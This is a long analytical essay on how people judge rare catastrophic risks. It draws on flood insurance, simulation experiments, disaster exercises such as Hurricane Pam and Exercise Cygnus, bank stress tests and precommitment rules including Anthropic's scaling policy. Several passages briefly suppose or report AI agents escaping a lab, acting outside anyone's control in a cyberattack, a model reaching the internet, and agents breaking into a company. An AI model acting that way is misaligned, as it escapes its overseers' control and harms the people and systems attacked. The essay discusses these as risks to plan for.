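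Buying more insurance isn't always a better decision, though. Chaudhry and colleagues also offered some participants insurance at nearly three times the expected loss. Fewer people bought it, but showing the 30-year odds raised purchases by about as much as it did at the fair price, which is a reason to suspect that people were partly just reacting to a bigger number. When the researchers showed some residents of flood-prone counties both the one-year and 30-year odds, purchases were 3 percentage points higher than among those who saw only the one-year odds and 2 points lower than among those who saw only the 30-year odds. So the 30-year odds seem to have given people useful information but also misled a few of them.

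Nobody in these experiments bought a real policy. Chaudhry and colleagues leave open for future research whether the effect persists when people face real prices and have other things to think about.

### Why the rate has to be stable

The 22% figure assumes that the chance of a flood is 1% in each of the 25 years. Chaudhry and colleagues worry about this assumption even for floods, because the climate is changing. The assumption is much harder to defend for AI. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% this year. If it stays there, the ten-year chance is 1%. If it doubles every year, the ten-year chance is 72%, and if better safeguards halve it every year, the ten-year chance is 0.2%. A ten-year figure therefore depends mostly on the assumed trend.

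Not knowing the yearly rate causes a separate problem. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the yearly risk is 10%, and otherwise there is no risk at all. This year's chance is then 1%, the same as for the house. But the 25-year chance is only about 9%, because there is a 90% chance that no risk exists in any year. Someone who compounded the 1% over 25 years would get 22%, more than double the correct figure.

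Restating AI risk over a longer period may also add little, because forecasters already tend to describe it that way. The median AI expert, for example, gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is easier to ignore. The method seems more promising for risks that labs consider one release at a time. The lab leader described earlier, who ignored any risk below 1 in 500, might hesitate at the 5% total for 50 releases, though that total assumes every release is equally risky.

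### Drawing outcomes from known odds

In a simulated experience, a computer holds a set of outcomes with known frequencies, and the user presses a button to draw them one at a time. This resembles the sampling experiments described earlier, except that the designer usually wants people to learn the true odds and often states them as well. Designers hope that people will understand a frequency better by watching the outcomes than by reading a number.

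Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, asked when people judge probabilities more accurately from experience than from description. The working-paper version, *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* (Soyer, 2015), describes two experiments. In the first, people worked on seven probability problems, and in the second, they had to interpret a statistical analysis to make an investment decision. Even people with little statistical knowledge answered accurately after watching simulated outcomes.

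A simulation can help by doing arithmetic that people find hard. For example, few people can calculate the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday, but anyone who generates a few hundred such groups will see it happen in about half of them. A stated chance of 1 in 1,000 needs no such calculation, so people who underweight it may already understand it.

Later researchers tested whether simulations change how people invest. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared numbers, simulated draws, graphs and a "risk tool" that combined them. People who used the tool put more of their money into a risky fund.

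In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) had 105 students invest about 20 Swiss francs in one of five products, ranging from a risk-free one to an unprotected share index. The students chose once after reading about the index's past returns and again after drawing 130 simulated returns. The second time, 35% switched to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one.

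For anyone hoping to make people more careful, that is the wrong direction. It may still have been an improvement for these students, who had been too afraid of ordinary losses. Their median estimate of the chance of losing money fell from 35% to 25%, close to the true 23%. But their median estimate of the chance of losing more than 20% fell from 10% to 5%, when the true figure was 9.4%. They gave the second estimate after 30 draws from the index, and a typical set of 30 would have included about three such losses, so bad luck in the draws doesn't easily explain it. (Individual estimates did get closer to the truth on average, because fewer of them were wildly wrong.)

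Lejarraga and colleagues (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions*, failed to reproduce the effect of the risk tool in four studies with 3,804 people. One study, closer to the problem of rare disasters, used a stock with a 2% chance in each period of a crash that wiped out about 70% of its value, which made it slightly worse on average than a safe deposit. People who read a numerical description put 47% of their money in the stock, compared with 52% to 56% for those who used the other tools. Among people who had already invested for 20 periods, those who read the description put in 40%, compared with 48% to 54% for the others. When the danger was a rare, large loss, the written description seems to have made people more cautious than the simulations did.

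Any effect may also be brief. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017) found in *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* that simulations seemed to change people's perception of an investment's risk in the short term, but not how they invested over longer periods.

### Walking through a virtual flood

A simulation can also show people the disaster itself without showing how often it happens. This could help because people may know the odds of a flood but not what one is like. Siegrist and Gutscher (2008), in *Natural Hazards and Motivation for Mitigation Behavior*, found that people who had not been through a flood strongly underestimated how bad it would feel.

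*After the virtual flood* reports an experiment in which 108 people in Amsterdam put on virtual-reality headsets and stacked sandbags against a house. They watched from its dry living room as the water rose outside, then visited the flooded house next door. Afterwards they played a game in which they owned a house for 25 years, with a 1% chance of flooding each year, and could spend up to 15,000 units of game money to limit the damage. One randomly chosen player would receive between €150 and €650, depending on the result.

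The headset group spent 7,600 units on average, compared with 6,400 for 276 people who played online without seeing the flood. In the headset group, 14% spent nothing, compared with 25% of the online group. Since the online group never came to the laboratory or wore a headset, the visit itself could explain part of the difference.

Four weeks later, 78 of the headset group played again and spent 6,700 units on average. This was not significantly less than they had spent before or significantly more than the comparison group had spent, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. They also reported no more flood protection in their own homes than before. The researchers hadn't told them what to install, and protecting a house from floods can require major alterations.

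Nearly half of the headset group said the virtual flood was milder than they had expected, and these participants spent less in the game than the others. A simulation that seems mild might therefore reassure people much as a near miss can.

The strongest result for any method in this section comes from a kitchen-fire study by Jansen and colleagues (2020), which *After the virtual flood* also describes. Some participants experienced a fire in virtual reality and others read safety instructions. They could then spend their participation fee on a fire blanket and take home leaflets about fire safety. The virtual fire led people to take more of these precautions, which cost some of them real money. But a fire blanket is cheap, and the researchers offered it on the spot. A lab executive who had experienced a simulated AI catastrophe would face a decision more like a $2 billion delay, probably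 weeks later and after talking to colleagues who had not been through the simulation.

### What an honest simulation would show

Suppose the lab in the earlier example builds a simulator of its release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe on each run, and 20 executives run it 100 times each. Each executive has a 0.999^100, or 90%, chance of seeing no catastrophe, so typically about 18 would see none and two would see at least one. The 18 would each have experienced 100 safe releases, and people tend to give a rare event less weight after a small sample without it. The other two would have seen a catastrophe in at least 1% of their runs, at least ten times the programmed rate. An executive would need about 690 runs for an even chance of seeing a catastrophe and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

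The computer could make 100,000 draws at once and report that about 100 ended in catastrophe. That would be accurate, but it is close to stating the odds.

The designers could also make the catastrophe happen every time, as in the virtual flood. This would be fair if viewers learned only how bad the catastrophe would be. But people who went through the virtual flood also rated a flood at their own home as more likely than before, although the simulation contained no information about how often floods happen. Executives who reacted the same way to a staged AI catastrophe would become more worried without new evidence of its probability. Someone who is sure that labs underweight the risk might welcome that, but the same staging could make people worry about a one-in-a-billion danger.

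A flood simulator can at least use flood records, although insurers know least about the rare, highly damaging events that matter most to them, according to *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*. For an AI catastrophe, whoever writes the program has to choose the probability. A run of 10,000 simulated releases would produce about ten catastrophes at a probability of 1 in 1,000, but at 1 in 100,000 it would have a 90% chance of producing none. Executives at two labs could each watch such a run and form opposite impressions because their programmers had assumed different probabilities. Simulating more releases would bring the results closer to the assumed probability, which could still be wrong.

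A simulator might be more useful for showing what follows from an assumption. In the earlier five-step attack example, the chance of success was 3% or 50%, depending on whether the steps were independent. Officials could switch between the two versions and watch how many simulated attacks succeeded. Hogarth and Soyer's results suggest that this would help officials understand the calculation, but they would still need evidence from real attacks to know which version to believe.

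## Scenario exercises, pre-mortems and stress tests

Officials and executives can also rehearse a disaster by talking it through and deciding what they would do. Governments have done this for hurricanes, pandemics and bank failures. In a few cases the real event followed within a few years, so investigators could check what the rehearsal had changed.

A rehearsal might change how likely people think the disaster is, what they plan to do about it, or what they spend and which rules they adopt. These effects are easy to confuse, but one can happen without the others. People can leave an exercise more worried without changing any plan, or write a good plan and never fund it.

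### How the methods work

A scenario exercise is a structured rehearsal or discussion of a hypothetical event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the US President's senior security advisers. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knew who was behind it. They discussed the options and recommended a response. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled, and the players reconsidered their advice. Analysts later compared the notes from all four groups and listed the questions the advice had depended on, and the tools and plans the players wished they had.

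Businesses more often use scenario planning, which covers several possible futures instead of one crisis. A shipping company might describe one future with cheap fuel and another with trade wars, then check how a new port would perform in each.

In a pre-mortem, a team that is about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has already failed. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team pools them and revises the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method.

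A bank stress test is mainly a calculation. A regulator describes a hypothetical recession, including how far house prices fall and unemployment rises, and the regulator or the bank estimates how much capital the bank would have left.

### Detailed stories can inflate the odds

People tend to judge an event as more likely when they see it broken down into specific ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%.

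Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will shut down the country's banks or power supply in the next ten years. Advisers then describe how the first such disaster might come about. The minister gives 6% to criminals, 5% to a hostile state, 5% to AI agents that escape from a lab and 4% to anything else. The total is now 20%, although the minister has learned nothing about how often any of these things happen.

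The minister still thinks there is a 90% chance of no disaster, so the probabilities add up to 110%. Scaling them down to 100% leaves the disaster at 18%, still nearly double the first answer. Describing the good outcomes just as carefully would help, but crisis exercises seldom do this. If the minister's total for those outcomes then rose from 90% to 130%, scaling everything down would put the disaster at 13%.

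Detail can also mislead because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents escape, a 30% chance that escaped agents reach a power company, and a 20% chance that the company fails to stop them. The whole story has a 0.6% chance of being true, well below the 5% the minister gave it.

Philip Tetlock reports this kind of inflation among experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Some raised their estimates for so many scenarios that the probabilities added up to more than one, although only one scenario could happen. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine each future.

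A higher estimate can be more accurate. The true share of deaths from natural causes was about 92%, and breaking the question down brought people's estimates closer to it. Someone who had never thought about how AI might cause a disaster could also have started too low. But with no record to check against, nobody can tell whether an exercise has corrected the minister's estimate or inflated it.

AI exercises seem to make at least some people more worried. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. The three lead facilitators report that running the game made them much more concerned about the consequences of a race, especially war. But the game starts from conditions that resemble a race, and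 one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its outcomes are weak evidence about what real governments would do.

A talk can have a similar effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and people became more confident in their estimates. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the book. The share who called the risk a global priority was already 93%, so it had little room to rise.

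Scenario planning may improve choices more than estimates. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with experts who judged long-range investments in transport. Working through a scenario made the experts favour an investment more or less, depending on how useful it would be in that future. Considering several scenarios made them favour more flexible options, but it did not reliably make them less sure of their judgements. This result is encouraging for unprecedented risks, because a flexible option can be a good choice even when nobody knows which future is likely. However, the experiments recorded only the experts' opinions and did not track actual investments.

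### Assuming that the plan has failed

In a pre-mortem, people treat failure as certain, so they don't have to judge how likely it is. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) tested the idea behind this by asking people to explain events described as either certain or uncertain, and as either past or future. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, but its timing made little difference.

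Klein later overstated the finding when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not test whether they were correct, so the extra reasons may have been too far-fetched to be useful.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the pre-mortem with other ways of criticising a plan. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had been too confident, and nobody carried out the plan to see whether it would have worked.

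Still, a pre-mortem takes little effort, and it may suit AI labs because participants don't have to agree on a probability. OpenAI's safety case for the training run it ended in September 2026 assumed that the model could not reach the internet. In a pre-mortem, staff would have started by supposing that the model had reached it, and asked how. They might have found the gap, or listed 40 other possibilities and missed it.

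### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. The near miss alarmed the state's emergency planners. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, recounts how they spent the next five years trying to get the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan.

The money came in 2004, and the planners had only about six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write the plan rather than to test an existing one. In July, more than 300 people spent eight days working through the effects of an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 in need of evacuation after it struck.

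Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. It killed fewer than 2,000 people, far fewer than in the scenario, partly because most residents had left before the storm. But the scenario was right about much of what emergency workers would face, including stranded residents, failing hospital generators and a state government that could not cope alone. The table compares what the planners wanted with what happened.

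| What the planners wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A follow-up workshop in September 2004 | FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, and the next workshop took place in July 2005 |
| 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before the storm | No level of government arranged them |
| Crews to take people to dry ground, and others to move them on from there | Crews rescued thousands, but many then waited for days without food, water or transport |
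| Temporary medical centres to assess the people rescued | Crews took some people to two of the three planned centres |
| A way to evacuate flooded hospitals and nursing homes | The planners had not found one |

Participants at the July 2005 workshop judged that their planning of transport for people was less than 10% done. New Orleans had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina struck.

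The Pam exercise improved plans, and the Senate's investigators concluded that it also improved the response. State and local officials argued that ideas from the exercise reduced the harm, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). They had an obvious reason to say so, but the rescue crews and medical centres support their claim.

The exercise was much less successful at getting money. FEMA had committed over $1.5 million to it by August 2005, yet the work stopped for lack of 1% of that amount. FEMA's former head of response recalled that the turning point came when the agency's director visited Asia after the December 2004 tsunami, returned "obsessed with catastrophic events" and backed more planning. A real disaster overseas apparently won support for planning that a detailed simulation of a local disaster had not.

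The government was also focused mostly on other threats. Only two of the more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 were about hurricanes, according to PBS (2006).

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the UK's response to a flu pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The participants held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The official report drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

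*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, describes a meeting of ministers in February 2017, after the exercise. Prime Minister Theresa May noted that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. The ministers agreed on further work but did not mention the exercise's main conclusion. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was to complete the work by early 2018.

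| What the exercise or the ministers called for | State of the work when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | Officials had drafted a bill |
| Ways to manage a large number of deaths | Officials had done some of the work |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Unfinished |
| Plans for pandemics with different characteristics | The board had left this out of its work plan |
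| A study of whether non-essential workers should stay at home | The board had left this out of its work plan |
| A study of more radical ways to stop a virus spreading | The board had left this out of its work plan |

In June 2020, months into the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The ministers' committee did not meet again after February 2017, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Brexit had a deadline, unlike a pandemic. But the board was already behind schedule, and Hallett concludes that it would have finished late even without Yellowhammer.

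Ministers had put a pandemic at the top of their list, so this looks more like a failure to act than a low estimate of the risk. People may also have rated the risk highly but still given it little weight when they assigned staff.

The exercise may even have reassured people. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had been informed about Cygnus and the readiness board and found this "reassuring", because a structure was in place to deal with the problem. A minister who hears that officials have rehearsed a disaster and set up a board can easily assume that they have also fixed the problems the rehearsal exposed. Hallett similarly says that, across the whole system, exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

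Better follow-up on Cygnus would not have been enough, because the exercise was about flu and began with the virus already widespread. Nobody practised stopping an outbreak early or rehearsed mass testing and lockdowns. Exercise Alice, also held in 2016, came closer. Officials imagined an outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. They listed 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS and a study of quarantine. The health department didn't assign the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing or the study.

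South Korea had a real MERS outbreak in 2015 and quarantined about 17,000 people. It then built up isolation rooms and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used them in January 2020. The two countries differ in many ways, so this isn't a clean comparison between experience and rehearsal, but it fits the pattern in flood insurance, which more people bought after a flood.

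Hallett was writing with hindsight, and people who investigate a disaster look for missed warnings. Katrina and Covid-19 are also famous because the responses went badly. If an exercise had led a government to fix a weakness and the next emergency had done little harm, no inquiry would have recorded it. These two cases therefore show that a detailed and largely accurate exercise can fail to change spending, but not how often that happens.

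A more recent exercise may have done better. In the autumn of 2025, thousands of people across the UK took part in Exercise Pegasus, which simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a statement to Parliament. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes a strategy based partly on the exercise's early findings. But the country had just lived through Covid-19, and Hallett's inquiry had told the government to replace its old strategy, so the exercise may have influenced how the money was spent more than whether it was provided at all.

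The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also tried to make exercises harder to ignore. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* call on governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six months. Outsiders could then count unfinished actions before the next emergency.

### When a bad result costs money

Bank stress tests often have a fixed consequence, unlike the Pam and Cygnus exercises. In early 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Banks that could not find private investors would have to take government money. Nine of the ten met the requirement without more government money.

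Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has used its stress test to set each large bank's capital requirement. Roughly, a bank must hold a minimum of 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets as capital, plus whatever share it would lose in the hypothetical recession. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of these assets and would lose $5 billion. It needs 4.5% + 5%, or $9.5 billion. If next year's test puts the loss at $7 billion, the bank needs $11.5 billion, and if it falls short, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. (The actual rule also counts some planned dividends and sets a lower limit on the second part.)

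This works even if the bankers don't believe a recession is likely, as long as they want to pay dividends. It partly answers the banker quoted by Haldane who had seen no reason to run a severe test before 2008.

Stress tests with consequences do seem to change how banks behave. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that US banks subject to stress tests reduced lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that the most affected banks cut back on small business loans in risky markets, but that total lending did not fall, because smaller banks took over some of the business. So the tests probably made the largest banks safer, although some of the risk may have moved to banks that regulators watched less closely.

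A stress test covers only the disaster its designers choose. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after interest rates rose. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise, and it lost heavily when withdrawals forced it to sell them (Fortune, 2023). A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, is worth only about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%.

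Roll Call (2023) reports that the bank had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's test and wasn't due to until 2024. Senator John Kennedy argued that the 2022 test would have made no difference, because it covered falling output, unemployment and defaults on commercial property. He compared it to testing someone for cholera when they might have Covid. A typical recession scenario even makes long-term government bonds look safe, because interest rates usually fall in a recession, which raises bond prices. A bank that prepared only for the test could have bought more of them.

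The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, replied that stress tests were not the main way to detect this danger and that the 2023 scenarios did include rising rates. But ordinary supervision had also failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and did too little about the problems they found. In testimony to the Senate, the economist Kupiec (2023) said that almost all the supervisors' demands concerned the bank's models and procedures, and none addressed how rising rates would affect it.

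Interest rates had risen before, yet regulators with decades of data left a rise out of a scenario, so the designers of an AI stress test will probably leave out something important too. Running several different scenarios and changing them with little notice would help. But passing a test with real penalties might make a lab even more confident than holding a discussion would, including about dangers the test didn't cover.

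### AI crisis games

Some AI exercises have led to better plans. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the first joint exercise between government and industry on an attack against an AI system, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In January 2025, the agency drew on that exercise and a second one to publish a guide to sharing information about such attacks.

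RAND's four groups, who faced the uncontrolled AI agents, mostly listed what the government lacked. They wanted to prepare for war if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help in shutting down networks if a rogue AI had. They could not do both, so they asked for a way to trace attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

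Measures like these are useful whether or not the scenario is likely. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports another example from ten exercises with 119 participants, who dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak. But the result was a wish list, roughly like the one Cygnus produced. To find out whether these exercises changed anything, someone would have to count a few years later how many items governments had paid for.

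The AI companies' own exercises seem to have a different purpose. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives didn't expect regulation to pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would propose after a first catastrophe.

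OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well rehearse technical responses too, and explaining AI to lawmakers before a crisis could lead to better laws. But an executive who expects a catastrophe and prepares mainly for the hearings afterwards isn't underestimating its probability. Preparing for hearings protects the company against its own share of the loss, which could make going ahead more attractive.

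Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises how such exercises become part of the case for taking a threat seriously. Lawson argues that cybersecurity has followed the same pattern for 30 years, in which experts imagine a catastrophe, journalists report that serious people are worried, and readers take the worry as evidence. A well-known RAND exercise, published in 1996, depicted devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. Now that the United States is at war with Iran, Lawson writes, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

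Lawson is right that the exercise itself is almost no evidence of how likely the disaster is, because its designers decide in advance that the disaster happens. Suppose the chance of a major AI attack in the next year is either 20% or 2%, and the two seem equally plausible. Sensible companies rehearse unlikely disasters too, so they might have a 95% chance of holding exercises if the figure is 20% and a 90% chance if it is 2%. News of the exercises should then raise the probability that the 20% figure is right from 50% to only 51%.

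The participants' reasons for worrying can still be evidence. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Some of them have seen models that the public hasn't, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. The insiders also have an interest in what Congress believes, so their forecast deserves some weight but not automatic trust. It is specific enough to check in October 2027.

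Lawson doesn't dismiss planning, and exercises can reveal problems that have little to do with how likely an event is. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. They had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. They also spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and one of the priorities they identified was to agree beforehand on what would count as one.

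## Precommitting to act: bank buffers, flood premiums and AI pause rules

Ministers who agree on what counts as a crisis can still argue about what to do when one comes. With precommitment, they settle that argument in advance by binding themselves to an action they will later be tempted to avoid. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders. AI labs have tried something similar with if-then commitments, in which a lab promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability.

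### Why it can help to decide early

Delaying a release costs money now and may prevent a disaster years later, but people tend to give immediate costs extra weight. Suppose an executive counts today's costs and benefits in full and later ones at half their value. A delay would cost $2 billion and prevent $3 billion in expected losses years later. A year before the release, both amounts lie in the future, so the executive compares $1 billion with $1.5 billion and favours the delay. On release day, the $2 billion counts in full while the prevented losses still count as $1.5 billion, so the executive refuses to delay. A binding rule signed a year earlier would have preserved the original decision.

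Thaler and Benartzi (2004) used this idea in *Save More Tomorrow*, which describes a plan that let employees promise part of their future pay rises to a pension. At the first company to try it, 78% of the employees who received the offer joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. They could leave at any time, but most stayed. (Savers don't have rivals who gain when they save, so the comparison flatters AI labs.)

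A rule can also keep a safe record from influencing a decision. In the warning experiments described earlier, students who read about a rare loss before their first choice took fewer risks than students who read the same warning after 50 rounds. A lab that writes its rule before it has released many powerful models is like the first group. Its leaders later only have to check whether the trigger has occurred, instead of judging how likely a catastrophe feels.

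Precommitment works only if people can measure the trigger and have agreed on the response in advance. Otherwise they will reopen the argument. Someone other than the person bound should enforce the rule, as Ulysses' crew did. Repealing the rule must also carry a penalty, or the person bound will repeal it as soon as it starts to hurt.

A rule that nobody can change is dangerous because the facts may change, and because people who write a rule straight after a frightening event may bind themselves to an overreaction. One compromise is to allow repeal only after a delay. If a lab had to give a year's notice before weakening its rule, it could still correct a mistake, but it couldn't drop the rule just to release a particular model.

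### Spain's savings formula

Banks normally set aside little money for bad loans in good years, because few loans have gone bad yet. From 2000, Spain's central bank made them save anyway, through what it called dynamic provisions. In the version that applied from 2005, each bank calculated

amount added to the buffer = α × growth in loans + β × total loans − provisions for loans already going bad

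Here α is a charge for the losses hidden in new lending, and β is the average yearly provision over a whole business cycle. For medium-risk loans, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%. Suppose a bank's medium-risk loans grow by €10 billion in a year, to €100 billion, and it needs only €0.1 billion for loans already going bad. It adds 0.18 + 0.65 − 0.1, or €0.73 billion, to the buffer. If lending then stops growing and the bank needs €2 billion for bad loans in a year, the result is 0.65 − 2, or −€1.35 billion, so it takes €1.35 billion out of the buffer.

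Spain's rule met the conditions about as well as any rule is likely to. Bankers did not have to believe that a crisis was coming, because a number in the accounts triggered the rule, a formula set the response, and the central bank enforced it. Banks could lobby against the rule but could not repeal it themselves.

Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina (2017) tested the effects of Spain's buffers in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*. They used the country's register of business loans to compare what different banks lent to the same firm at the same time, which separates a bank's willingness to lend from the firm's wish to borrow. When the crisis came, firms whose banks had a buffer one percentage point larger received about 9 percentage points more credit. Their employment was about 6 points higher, and they were about 1 point more likely to survive.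 One percentage point is a big difference between banks, though, since Spanish banks' total accumulated loan provisions were only 1.3% of their assets at the end of 2007, according to Saurina's *Dynamic Provisioning* (2009).

The buffers did much less to restrain the boom. Banks that had to save more lent less, but the firms they served borrowed from other banks instead, so total credit to those firms barely changed. Spain still had an enormous property crash. By late 2013, more than 13% of bank loans were in trouble, and the government had borrowed about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue banks. If the banks eventually lost half the money in the troubled loans, they would lose about 6.5% of all loans, several times what they had saved.

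The formula produced buffers that were too small for the disaster, partly because its averages came from earlier Spanish lending, which had included a recession but no property crash on this scale. A ceiling also limited each buffer to 125% of α times total loans. For the bank in the example, the ceiling is €2.25 billion, which would run out before the end of a second year as bad as the first. Precommitment had solved the problem of willpower, but the regulators had still underestimated how bad a crisis could be, much as British banks had in their stress tests.

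### Flood premiums, 2012 to 2014

By 2012 the US flood insurance programme owed the Treasury more than $17 billion, mainly because of Hurricane Katrina. About a fifth of its policyholders paid subsidised premiums, often less than half of what their risk justified. In July 2012 Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Act to phase the subsidies out. Premiums on second homes and businesses would rise by 25% a year until they matched the risk. Anyone who bought a subsidised home would have to pay the full rate at once. The law also ended a rule that let owners keep their old premium when a new flood map showed a higher risk.

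The law's supporters had accepted the cost while it was distant, but then some owners faced increases of thousands of dollars a year, and buyers backed out of sales. Maxine Waters, one of the two members of Congress the law was named after, called for a delay. In March 2014, less than 21 months after the law passed, Congress restored the subsidy for home buyers and the protection against new maps, refunded some of the increases and capped most yearly rises at 18%. The House passed the changes 306 to 91. The 25% increases stayed in place for second homes and businesses.

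Premiums on subsidised main homes now had to rise by at least 5% a year on average. A premium that starts at 40% of the full rate takes almost 19 years to reach the full rate at 5% a year, compared with just over four years at 25%.

The 2012 law had a clear trigger, a fixed schedule and an agency to carry it out, but a later Congress could undo it with an ordinary vote. The people who wanted it undone faced large bills, while everyone else stood to save only a little tax from keeping it. Hurricane Sandy struck between the vote to pass the law and the vote to undo it, so even a vivid reminder of the danger didn't protect the rule.

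Forgetting the risk is probably only part of the explanation. The 2012 law had called for a study of whether people could afford the new premiums, and the agency hadn't finished it when the increases began. Some of the new maps were also in dispute. A slower schedule with help for poorer owners might have lasted, and it would have been fairer.

### Anthropic's pause rule

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when, as Anthropic recalls, language models were essentially chat interfaces. The policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with this design, describes the original as a public promise not to build or release a model that could do catastrophic damage until adequate safeguards were in place. If a model reached a capability threshold before the safeguards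 were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

The promise was always less firm than it sounded. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that the second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was on track to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

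Anthropic credits the old rule with several achievements. To meet the rule's requirements for chemical and biological weapons, the company built filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it put the full set of safeguards in place in May 2025. Anthropic might have built the filters without a rule, but it believes that making them a condition of launch sped up the work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed. California, New York and the EU later began to require published safety frameworks.

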